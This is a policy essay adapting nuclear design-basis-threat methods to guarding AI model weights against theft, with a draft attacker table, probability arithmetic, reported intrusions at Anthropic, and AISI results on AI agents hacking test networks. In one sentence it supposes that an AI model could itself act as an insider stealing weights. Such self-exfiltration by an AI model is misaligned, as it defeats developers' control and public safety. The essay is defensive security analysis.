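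To choose such values, the agency needs evidence about who is trying to steal models, and AI developers hold much of it. The IAEA suggests getting information on computer threats from commercial firms and looking at threats to other critical infrastructure as possible analogues. Developers would have to report where they keep copies of their weights, as well as attempted intrusions and suspicious approaches to their staff. The agency could start from RAND's five grades of attacker, but it would need to check the numbers against its own evidence and split the third grade into outsiders and insiders.

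The rule that an adversary's characteristics must plausibly occur together also carries over, though it would exclude fewer combinations. Hackers can buy software, stolen passwords or an employee's help, whereas warehouse thieves cannot buy the militants' readiness to die. The agency would still reject some combinations, such as a resentful employee who has no outside contacts but has a budget of $1 billion. The developer could then plan against two or three complete attacker profiles, as well as checking its defences against RAND's 38 methods one at a time.

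Ignoring existing defences when defining the threat matters even more for weights than for nuclear material, because a software defence can disappear faster than a fence. An engineer can open a network connection in a minute, perhaps by mistake, so the agency could not leave out remote attackers just because the weights were on an isolated network. Developers may be frustrated that the agency seems to disregard defences they have already paid for, but those defences would count later, when inspectors judge whether the protection is good enough.

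Developers already exclude some attackers in their published policies and sometimes give a reason. Under the nuclear method, they would have to record every reason and check that it still held. If a developer had excluded criminal gangs because no gang had ever offered a stolen model for sale, it would have to reconsider as soon as one did. The agency would need the power to read these records and overrule an exclusion, since a company that saves money by excluding an attacker should not be the only one to judge whether the reason is sound.

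A public outline with protected details would also suit AI. Outsiders can read a developer's general description of its attackers but cannot tell whether a more detailed one exists. Under the NRC's arrangement, the public would see the kinds of capability, such as hacking, bribery and compromised suppliers, and cleared staff would see the quantities. The developer would need such staff and somewhere safe to keep the document. An agency doing this for AI could not copy the looser handling rules that the NRC now proposes, because it would have to protect its figures from foreign intelligence services.

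Testing a developer's defenses against the specified attacker would in some ways be easier than testing a nuclear site's. Testers can use real hacking tools on the developer's real network and try to copy a dummy file, without the lasers and simulated explosives used in nuclear exercises. They can start without warning most of the staff. The agency would have to give the testers the attributes in the threat statement, including help from an employee, and the developer would have to let them work and then fix the weaknesses they found. A private testing firm probably could not imitate the best foreign intelligence services, so the government would have to lend its own teams.

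### A theft that leaves nothing missing

An operator can discover a theft of plutonium by checking the inventory, because the stolen material is missing. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the developer has to monitor who reads the weights and how much data leaves its systems.

Police can recover stolen plutonium by stopping the lorry that carries it, so pursuit is a real second line of defence at a nuclear site. Pursuit can do little more than punish a thief who steals model weights, because police who seize the thief's computer cannot know how many other copies exist.

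Delay still works if the developer limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on outbound bandwidth around the systems that hold the weights, to prevent theft even if other measures fail. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the outbound link carries one megabyte a second. Copying them would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, even if the thieves used the whole link. If the developer could notice and stop the unusual traffic within a week, it would have about 16 days to spare. At 100 megabytes a second, copying would take less than six hours, so a response within a week would be far too slow.

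Engineers make the same comparison when they weigh the time a saw takes to cut through a door against the time guards take to respond. But a thief who used only a tenth of the slower link's capacity, to blend in with normal traffic, would need about 231 days. How long the developer has to keep looking for small, steady losses would therefore depend on whether the threat statement includes protracted theft.

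### An attack that can be repeated

The IAEA expects a thief of nuclear material to need more than a cyberattack, but a cyberattack alone can be enough to steal model weights. Failing is also less risky for hackers. Raiders who fail at a nuclear site may die or go to prison, while hackers who fail from another country may lose only some time and a few tools, and can try again the next day.

Small chances add up when a state runs many operations. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The developer would defeat 98% of attempts, far more than the 60% that the invented country required of its nuclear site, and would still probably lose the weights. To keep the chance of losing them over 50 attempts to 10%, it would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.2%.

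Catching failed attempts also reduces the total chance of theft. Suppose that after each failure the developer has a 20% chance of noticing the attackers and shutting them out permanently. The chance of theft then falls from 64% to about 9% because the attackers get fewer than five attempts on average, even though each attempt is no harder than before. Permanent exclusion is an optimistic assumption for a foreign intelligence service, which could return with a new team and new tools.

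Real attempts are not independent. If all 50 rely on the same flaw, and the developer's systems don't have it, they are no more likely to succeed than one attempt. If the attackers learn from each failure, later attempts will have more than a 2% chance and the total chance of a success will exceed 64%. An agency could not calculate that total precisely, but it should specify how effective protection must be over a year, and against how many attempts.

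That standard is also harder to test. If the true chance of success per attempt were 2%, testers would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so a single exercise in which they fail is weak evidence of security. Testers would learn more by recording how many layers of protection they got through each time, much as the NRC used to record a "marginal" result when mock attackers disabled part of a target set.

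### A foreign state as the main adversary

Nuclear rules mostly leave defense against foreign states to the government. For the most capable AI models, the same approach would leave the attackers with the strongest reason to steal and the most resources out of the design basis threat.

Making the government responsible for those attackers still leaves the developer with most of the work. Soldiers can guard a power plant from outside its fence, but government specialists need access to a company's network to defend it. Sending them after the weights have been copied is also of little use. The government therefore has to help before the attack, with warnings, staff vetting and tests, while the developer builds and runs the defences.

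A developer also has to consider that the AI model itself might act as an insider.

### A draft threat statement for weight theft

The draft below applies the IAEA's model table to the invented country, with invented values. The agency's threat assessment describes criminal hackers who sell what they steal, employees who might take the weights to a rival company, and a foreign intelligence service. These three replace the IAEA table's armed and unarmed columns. The developer is mainly responsible for protecting against the first two, and the government for protecting against the third and anyone else stronger than the first two.

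| Attribute | Developer's part: criminal hackers | Developer's part: insiders | Government's part: foreign service | Change to the IAEA row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action** | | | | |
| Theft | Copying, all at once or in pieces | Copying, in pieces | Copying, all at once or in pieces | Altered |
| Sabotage | – | – | – | Dropped |
| **Common** | | | | |
| Number | 8 | 2 | 200 | Kept |
| Funding | $1 million | $10,000 | $100 million | Altered |
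| Insider support | Active, non-violent | Active, non-violent | Active, non-violent | Kept |
| Number of insiders | 1 | 2 | 3 | Added |
| Pressure on insiders | Bribes | None | Bribes and threats | Added |
| Knowledge of the target | Details from earlier leaks | Procedures and layout | Procedures, suppliers and key staff | Added |
| Tactics | Stealth | Stealth | Stealth | Kept |
| Planning skills | Can plan a diversion | Know the layout | Can attack in smaller groups | Kept |
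| Attempts a year | 50 | 1, over several months | 300 | Added |
| **Physical** | | | | |
| Willing to kill | – | – | – | Dropped |
| Willing to die | – | – | – | Dropped |
| Pathway | Network | Normal access | Network, road | Altered |
| Weapons | – | – | – | Dropped |
| Explosives | – | – | – | Dropped |
| Tools | None | Tools on site | Power tools | Kept |
| Technical skills | None | Operating equipment | Disabling communications lines | Kept |
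| Insider's role | None | Site pass | Maintains equipment | Kept |
| **Cyber** | | | | |
| Software | Bought malware | Standard | Own tools | Kept |
| Expertise | Social engineering | Know the company's IT | Developing new tools | Kept |
| Hardware | Computers | Computers | Computers, routers, connection to cables | Kept |
| Influence over supply chain | No | No | Yes | Kept |
| Persistence | Six months | One year | Several years | Altered |
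| Insider's role | Third-party vendor | Administrator | Administrator or third-party vendor | Kept |

Three of the four added rows come from the IAEA's twenty attributes. The fourth, attempts per year, follows the IAEA's advice to consider "the potential frequency of attacks" (para. 5.14). The altered rows use amounts and durations instead of yes-or-no or high-or-low entries, and add the network to the possible pathways.

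The agency dropped sabotage because this statement covers only theft. A separate statement would have to cover attackers who want to tamper with a model or destroy it.

The agency dropped the four rows on violence because it found no group in its assessment that both wanted weights and was ready to use weapons, and because the foreign service avoids anything that would prove who was responsible. It could not have dropped them because hacking is easier than breaking in, since that is true only while the company's network is reachable. The company might later cut the network off, which would leave a physical break-in as one of the few remaining routes. The agency therefore kept "road" as a pathway for the foreign service, and recorded that it would restore the rows if there were new evidence of armed interest in weights.

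If the design basis threat assumes fifty attempts a year, the developer must stop attempts and also count the ones that fail. If it assumes that the insider is a contractor's employee, background checks on the company's own staff are not enough.

The developer's part alone would not protect it from the foreign service. If the developer cut each attempt's chance of success to 0.2%, the hackers' 50 attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. The service's 300 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time, even with no more skill. The government can reduce the number of attempts in ways a company can't, for instance by expelling intelligence officers. The government's part should therefore list specific duties, such as vetting everyone with direct access to the weights, warning the company within a day of learning about a planned theft, and providing testers every year.

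### The insider row and the Mythos incident

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed person and on documents, reported that a few members of a private online forum began using the model on the day Anthropic announced the plan. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic.

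*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, besides relying on the credentials, the group guessed where the model was located from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had obtained that knowledge from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor, according to The Next Web.

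The incident supports two entries in the draft. The row for the insider's role would have missed this case if it had listed only employees. The IAEA's model table already includes "third party vendor" as a value, and its guide warns that an adversary may become an insider by being hired as a contractor. The guess about the model's location supports the row for knowledge of the target. That knowledge came from a leak at a different company.

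The incident is weaker evidence about theft, because the group used the model as a customer would and no one reported that it copied the weights. A contractor who can send questions to a model may have no access to the file that contains its weights. But the agency should not remove vendors from the statement for that reason, because the separation between using a model and reaching its weights is an existing defence.

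It also shows a weakness in screening by capability. As far as the reports show, the forum members had modest skills and no plan to harm anyone, so officials might well have excluded them, but they succeeded because of the contractor. An agency should ask what a group could do with an insider's help before excluding it as too weak.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Giving more people access raises the overall risk in the same way that repeated attempts do. If each of 3,000 people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing their access in a year, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 26%. With 100 people, it would be 1%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily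 the forum had succeeded.

In a deliberate test in October, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The agents entered through other companies' business software rather than their staff, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. The fullest of these reports is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post.

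Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that the testers had not reached any model weights. The two companies disagree about how much the result matters for national security, and Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another company who reviewed the findings for the Post, said they were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

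Based on this test, the agency should add "suppliers' software" to the hackers' pathway in the draft. Neither the insider rows nor the supply-chain row describes what Cathedral did, because it needed no bribed employee and no influence over how the supplier made its product. The stolen chats also show why a developer shouldn't keep its protected threat statement in ordinary office systems.

### Who would enforce it?

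A threat statement needs someone to write it and check compliance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, studies how other American industries handle security rules. The stated count is seven regimes, but the overview lists eight: nuclear power, chemical plants, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services and two kinds of government contracting. The report also draws on published literature and on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025. The interviews used RAND's security levels to explore which protections AI companies find hardest and where government could help.

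The case studies give reasons to doubt self-assessment. The US health department at first relied mainly on health organisations to judge their own compliance with patient-data rules, and found widespread failures when it began auditing them. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own computer security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures such as multifactor authentication. AI developers are in a similar position when they decide which attackers to defend against and then judge their own defences.

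Government agencies had problems too. The number of investigators enforcing the health-data rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its computer security guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and the law behind its chemical security programme lapsed in 2023. An AI agency with too few staff could easily let its threat statement go out of date in the same way.

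Mitch and colleagues describe four options for AI and rate each one:

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department inspects developers of high-risk models and can suspend their operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security standards before federal agencies may use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
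| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and can withdraw a certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Government shares intelligence, testing and staff vetting with willing developers | Low | Low | Low |

Government enforcement most resembles nuclear licensing. Developers would register their models and submit security plans, and the institute would review the plans, inspect sites and run its own hacking tests. Mitch and colleagues consider this option the most likely to protect against foreign states. An industry consortium could write the developer's part of a threat statement from its members' incident reports, but it could not commit the government to the government's part. Voluntary cooperation could supply vetting and testers but would not oblige anyone to use them.

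The ratings are judgements, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They could not say which approach produces the best security because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. They looked mainly at American rules, and some features of those rules may reflect political compromise. Some federal experts were reluctant to be interviewed during a change of administration, and few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time. The study is stronger evidence that companies fall short without independent checks than that any particular regime, including the nuclear one, would work for AI.

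### Would nuclear-style security stifle research?

The main objection to this approach is that it would hinder research. Mitch and colleagues raise the general concern that strict rules favour rich companies and make it harder for small ones to enter the market. Strict rules could also slow the rich companies, which might help competitors in countries such as China that do not face similar rules.

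The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes measures that would delay research. It would cut the developer's protected network off from the outside world and keep each set of systems with direct access to the weights in a single building. Any code would need testing and approval before running there. Large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. If an experiment takes two days and approval adds a third day, a researcher who runs one experiment at a time completes 10 in 30 days instead of 15.

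The strictest rules need not cover everything. In the same draft, AI models run research experiments on the wider protected network, outside the systems that hold the weights. A regulator could also keep the full design basis threat for the few developers whose models are most dangerous and give smaller ones a short list of fixed measures, as nuclear regulators do for hospitals. Mitch and colleagues add that common rules can make security less of a competitive disadvantage, because each company's rivals have to pay for it too.

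That last argument fails for foreign rivals who face no such rules. For them, the argument is that stealing the weights would help them more than facing a slower competitor would. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. At the 64% chance of theft calculated earlier, its expected lead is about 4.4 months. If better monitoring cuts the chance to 9%, the developer comes out ahead unless security delays it by more than about seven months.

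The result depends heavily on the chance that each theft attempt succeeds. If that chance were 0.1% instead of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be only about 5%, and the same monitoring would be worth about two weeks of delay. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the chance per attempt for any AI developer. Tests against a specified attacker could at least narrow the range, so a developer that considers strict security too expensive has its own reason to want them.

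## What does AI assistance do to the attributes and to the pace of review?

Even a reliable estimate of an attacker's chance of success would not stay accurate for long, because attackers now use AI agents. These systems can work for hours without supervision, finding weaknesses in a network and writing code to exploit them. Agents greatly change some rows of a threat statement and barely affect others.

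### Why a label hides the change

As with drones, the label for a type of adversary would not show the change AI makes. The phrase "criminal groups" would read the same in a rule from 2023 as in one from today, although those groups could now use as many AI agents as they could pay for.

An official can check a list of attributes one row at a time. In the draft statement for weight theft, the official might keep the criminal hacker group at eight members, add AI agents to the software row and raise the number of attempts from 50 a year to 500. The developer could then see which of its assumptions had changed.

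Labels are also becoming less reliable for telling strong attackers from weak ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a software framework for attacks by AI agents. If a gang and an intelligence service run the same tool, officials have to distinguish them by other attributes, such as inside help and infrastructure.

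### Attribute by attribute

| Attribute | Effect of AI assistance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation and intentions | Small | Better tools do not change what an attacker wants |
| Number of people | Large for computer work, small for physical work | Agents can replace hackers but not people at a gate |
| Technical skill | Large for computer work, smaller for manual work | A model can write and test code, but someone still has to use the saw |
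| Planning skills | Large | A model can generate and compare many plans |
| Knowledge of the target | Large | A model can combine scattered public documents |
| Persistence | Large | Agents do not get tired or bored |
| Funding | Large | The same money buys more attempts |
| Influence over supply chain | Moderate | Agents can search suppliers' software, but tampering with equipment takes access |
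| Inside help | Moderate | Agents can deceive employees, but a willing accomplice still has to agree |
| Willingness to kill or die | Small | This depends on the people involved |
| Weapons, explosives, transport | Small | Someone has to obtain them and bring them to the site |
| State infrastructure | Small | States build it over decades |

The first row follows *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The other ratings are judgements, and the evidence for them varies.

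A threat statement should list unwitting and active insiders separately, because AI affects them differently. An unwitting insider only has to believe a message, and models write convincing ones. AI might also help an attacker find a resentful employee and write the first message, but the employee still has to decide to betray an employer, and AI can't remove the fear of prison.

Renting a better AI model does not give a gang the state infrastructure behind an OC5 operation, so AI probably narrows the gaps between RAND's lower grades more than the gap between OC5 and the grades below it.

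### What this means for nuclear sites

Two reports cover AI and attacks on nuclear sites. Lackner and Kara wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, produced *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). Both draw on the same 2025 workshops, which the Forum funded, so they amount to one body of expert opinion. Neither reports tests of models, and both predate the large gains in AI hacking ability during 2026.

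Lackner and Kara divide an attack into target selection, planning and skill-building, and execution. The experts generally agreed that AI would help most in the first two phases. Licence applications, environmental assessments and court records already contain more about nuclear sites than most attackers could work through unaided. A model could combine these documents and perhaps infer what officials had removed from them. At the most dangerous sites, however, attackers would probably still need physical access to carry out the attack.

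An attacker who chooses targets better can succeed more often without becoming stronger. Suppose a country has ten sites. Nine would stop a certain group 80% of the time, and the tenth would stop it only 40% of the time. The group would succeed 24% of the time if it picked a site at random (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) and 60% of the time if it could identify the weak site.

Better planning by attackers would also matter at a single site. In the earlier example with three layers of sensors, effectiveness was 0.68 against attackers with the old cutting tools. If they found a way past the outer fence that its sensor did not cover, only the building wall's sensor would give the guards enough time. Effectiveness would fall to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, below the required 0.60, even with the same saws, weapons and number of attackers.

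The Frontier Model Forum says that AI accelerates existing threats, and that physical barriers and mature security rules substantially reduce the danger to nuclear sites. Model weights lack physical barriers. The Forum also suggests that it may be better to test and strengthen nuclear sites than to concentrate on what AI models can do. This suits the Forum, an AI industry group, because others would do most of the work. Lackner and Kara agree that most of the burden will fall on the nuclear side, because attackers can easily remove the safeguards from models they can download. That reason holds regardless of who paid for the workshops.

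Some of the experts doubted how much the newest models add, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. This objection is fair for the claim about target selection but weaker for cyberattacks, where evaluators have measured large differences between successive generations of models.

Lackner and Kara add that a "static, checklist approach to nuclear security" cannot keep up with changing models. This criticism applies most directly to prescriptive rules, but it also applies to a design basis threat that nobody revises.

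### How good are AI models at hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes some of the most detailed measurements. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then uses each model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes.

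In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

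These figures probably understate what the models can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. The test also has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Other estimates are similar. Results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, according to AISI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research that used ten professional security experts for comparison. At a 50% success rate, the study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

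AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break through from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Those early ranges had no active defenders, and the models began with a foothold inside the network.

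On December 1, AISI reported results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate parts of the network for general business, administration and research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than The Last Ones does. The designers had not planted a route in, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

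*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. On the other hand, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

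The strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and can monitor use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and AI, reports that a joint British and American test in July 2026 found a larger difference in reliability. The open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

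### Why headcount and budget mislead

RAND allows its weakest attacker, OC1, a budget of $1,000. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy costs $168, so that budget would cover five runs. Done one after another, they would take about 77 hours, or just over three days. Someone who did this would still count as OC1 by headcount, money and time.

This does not prove that amateurs can now break into an AI developer, because real companies may be harder to break into than Zero Energy and the public version of the model has safeguards. But a developer can no longer tell how much skill to expect from an attacker by the size of their team and budget.

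Prices change quickly too. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The work became about 45 times cheaper, but a row giving the attackers $1 million would have stayed the same. This is an extreme case. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was about 2.5 times cheaper than the closed model AISI compared it with.

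A better row would describe the work an attacker can get done. It could give the length of expert task the attacker's agents can complete, their success rate, the cost per success and the number of attempts they can run at once. The invented agency might write, "completes 20-hour expert tasks half the time, at $400 a success, with up to 100 attempts at once". Testers could then choose a model that fits the description and spend the same amount.

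Cost per success matters more than cost per attempt. A model that costs $1 a run and succeeds once in 100 tries costs $100 per success, the same as a model that costs $80 a run and succeeds eight times in ten. But the cheaper model would fail an average of 99 times per success, which gives the developer far more chances to notice the attempts.

The statement should still include the number of people, because better software does not put more people at a gate. People also limit what AI agents can achieve, because someone may have to check the work. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that in one espionage campaign, people had to check the AI model's work because it often overstated its findings and invented results. The agency should therefore list the people who take part and the work that their agents can do in separate rows.

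### What attackers have done so far

Attacks on real organisations have been less sophisticated than those in the tests. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with frameworks that security testers designed for legitimate use. According to Martin, the agency judged that the frameworks made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

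The NCSC also said that these attacks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but warned that future tools might put more emphasis on stealth. The agency writing a threat statement should therefore keep "stealth" in the tactics row, even though most current AI-assisted attacks would not justify including it.

Cheaper attacks can defeat a defence that depends on attackers making few attempts, even if the attacks are not new. At the earlier 0.2% chance of success per attempt, going from 50 attempts to 500 equally unskilled ones would raise the chance of theft from about 10% to about 63% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

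A week after its report on real attacks, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two are compatible because the report describes what attackers did with the tools they had, while the response concerns what the strongest models can do with their safeguards off.

Evidence from incidents arrives late. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said on November 3 they had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The two statements cover slightly different things, but an agency that waited for incidents before changing its threat statement would always be behind. The IAEA's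 advice to include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated allows an agency to act sooner.

### How quickly a threat statement goes out of date

If a measure of attackers' capability doubles every *d* months, a threat statement that is *T* months old understates it by this factor:

factor = 2^(T/d)

With a doubling time of six months, a statement is out of date by a factor of 2² = 4 after 12 months and 2³ = 8 after 18 months. The table repeats the calculation for the published estimates over 12 to 18 months, the IAEA's example of a review interval.

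| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Factor after 12 months | Factor after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking tasks since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Illustration | 6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Lyptus, hacking tasks since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 | 7.2 | 19.5 |

If a threat statement assumed agents that could reliably complete two-hour tasks, at AISI's latest rate the best agents would be completing 28-hour tasks 18 months later. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast or a law, and even its longest task could not confirm a 28-hour horizon.

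A model whose time horizon has doubled can reliably complete tasks twice as long, but it doesn't necessarily work twice as fast or break into twice as many companies. Much of a theft may not depend on the model at all. Suppose a thief needs 10 days to break in and then 23 days to copy the weights through the slow outbound link described earlier. If AI halved the time needed to break in, the theft would take 28 days instead of 33, only 15% less. Even if the break-in were instant, the copying would still take 23 days.

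Scores can also understate the effect of a gain in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network, while its successors succeeded every time. An official cannot work out the size of such a step from a doubling time. The calculation is best used to decide when to reassess the threat, and tests against the developer's own defences can then show what the change means.

### Keeping the statement current

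Shorter review cycles are the simplest remedy. To keep the factor below two at AISI's latest rate, the agency would have to review the statement at least every 4.7 months. With quarterly reviews the factor would reach about 1.6, but only if the agency could issue each revision immediately. Even the quickest American order after September 11 took 5.5 months. With that delay, the information behind a quarterly statement would be 8.5 months old by the time the next version replaced it, and the factor would reach 3.5.

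Between yearly reviews, the agency could save time by reviewing only the rows that AI changes quickly and leaving the others, such as the number of rifles, for the yearly review. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every quarter in "live-fire" exercises. These would supply fresh evidence for the reviews. Nevo also expects attackers to adopt AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate, approve and coordinate before they use them.

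Triggers tied to model evaluations would start a review when AI capabilities change, regardless of the date. Similarly, according to Zhang, nearly all safety policies published by AI developers set capability thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crossing one requires the company to add safeguards. In the invented country, the agency might have to review the cyber rows within 30 days if any model breaks into a defended test network in half of its attempts. The rule would apply to every developer's models, since attackers can use anyone's model.

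Such triggers are more useful because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If attackers can download an equivalent model 4 to 7 months after a closed one passes the test, the agency has roughly that long to revise the statement. It may have less time if attackers buy resold access to the closed model.

The agency would have to choose its triggers carefully, because a rule that applied only to new models would have missed the newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the first. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Once every new model passes a test, the test gives no warning about the next one. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can show that a system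 is dangerous but not that it is safe. The agency should therefore bring a review forward when a trigger occurs, but never postpone one because no trigger has occurred.

Setting a margin in advance means designing for the attacker expected at the end of the cycle. This gives the developer time to build, but the forecast may be badly wrong. An agency that set a 12-month margin in November 2025 from AISI's estimate at the time would have multiplied the time horizon by 2.8. Three months later, the new estimate implied a multiplier of 5.9. Planning for the fastest estimate would be safer but could make the developer pay for protection it never needs.

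Heightened security measures work fastest when they are agreed in advance. The developer might agree that, within a day of a trigger, it will halve the speed of its outbound link and require a third approver. At a nuclear site, the threat level can fall again after police arrest a gang, but AI capability is unlikely to fall. Researchers would therefore have to work under these measures until the agency revised the statement. The agency needs a deadline for the revision, or the emergency measures will become permanent without anyone deciding they should.

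The best combination is probably a quarterly review of the cyber rows, triggers for an earlier review, and elevated measures during the drafting period. Margins are most useful in defences that do not depend on forecasting the attacker's skill. A limit on how fast data can leave the building constrains a highly skilled agent as much as a poor one, provided the agent cannot change the limit. The physical limit that Thiergart and colleagues propose, rather than a software one, is therefore a good early investment for a developer.
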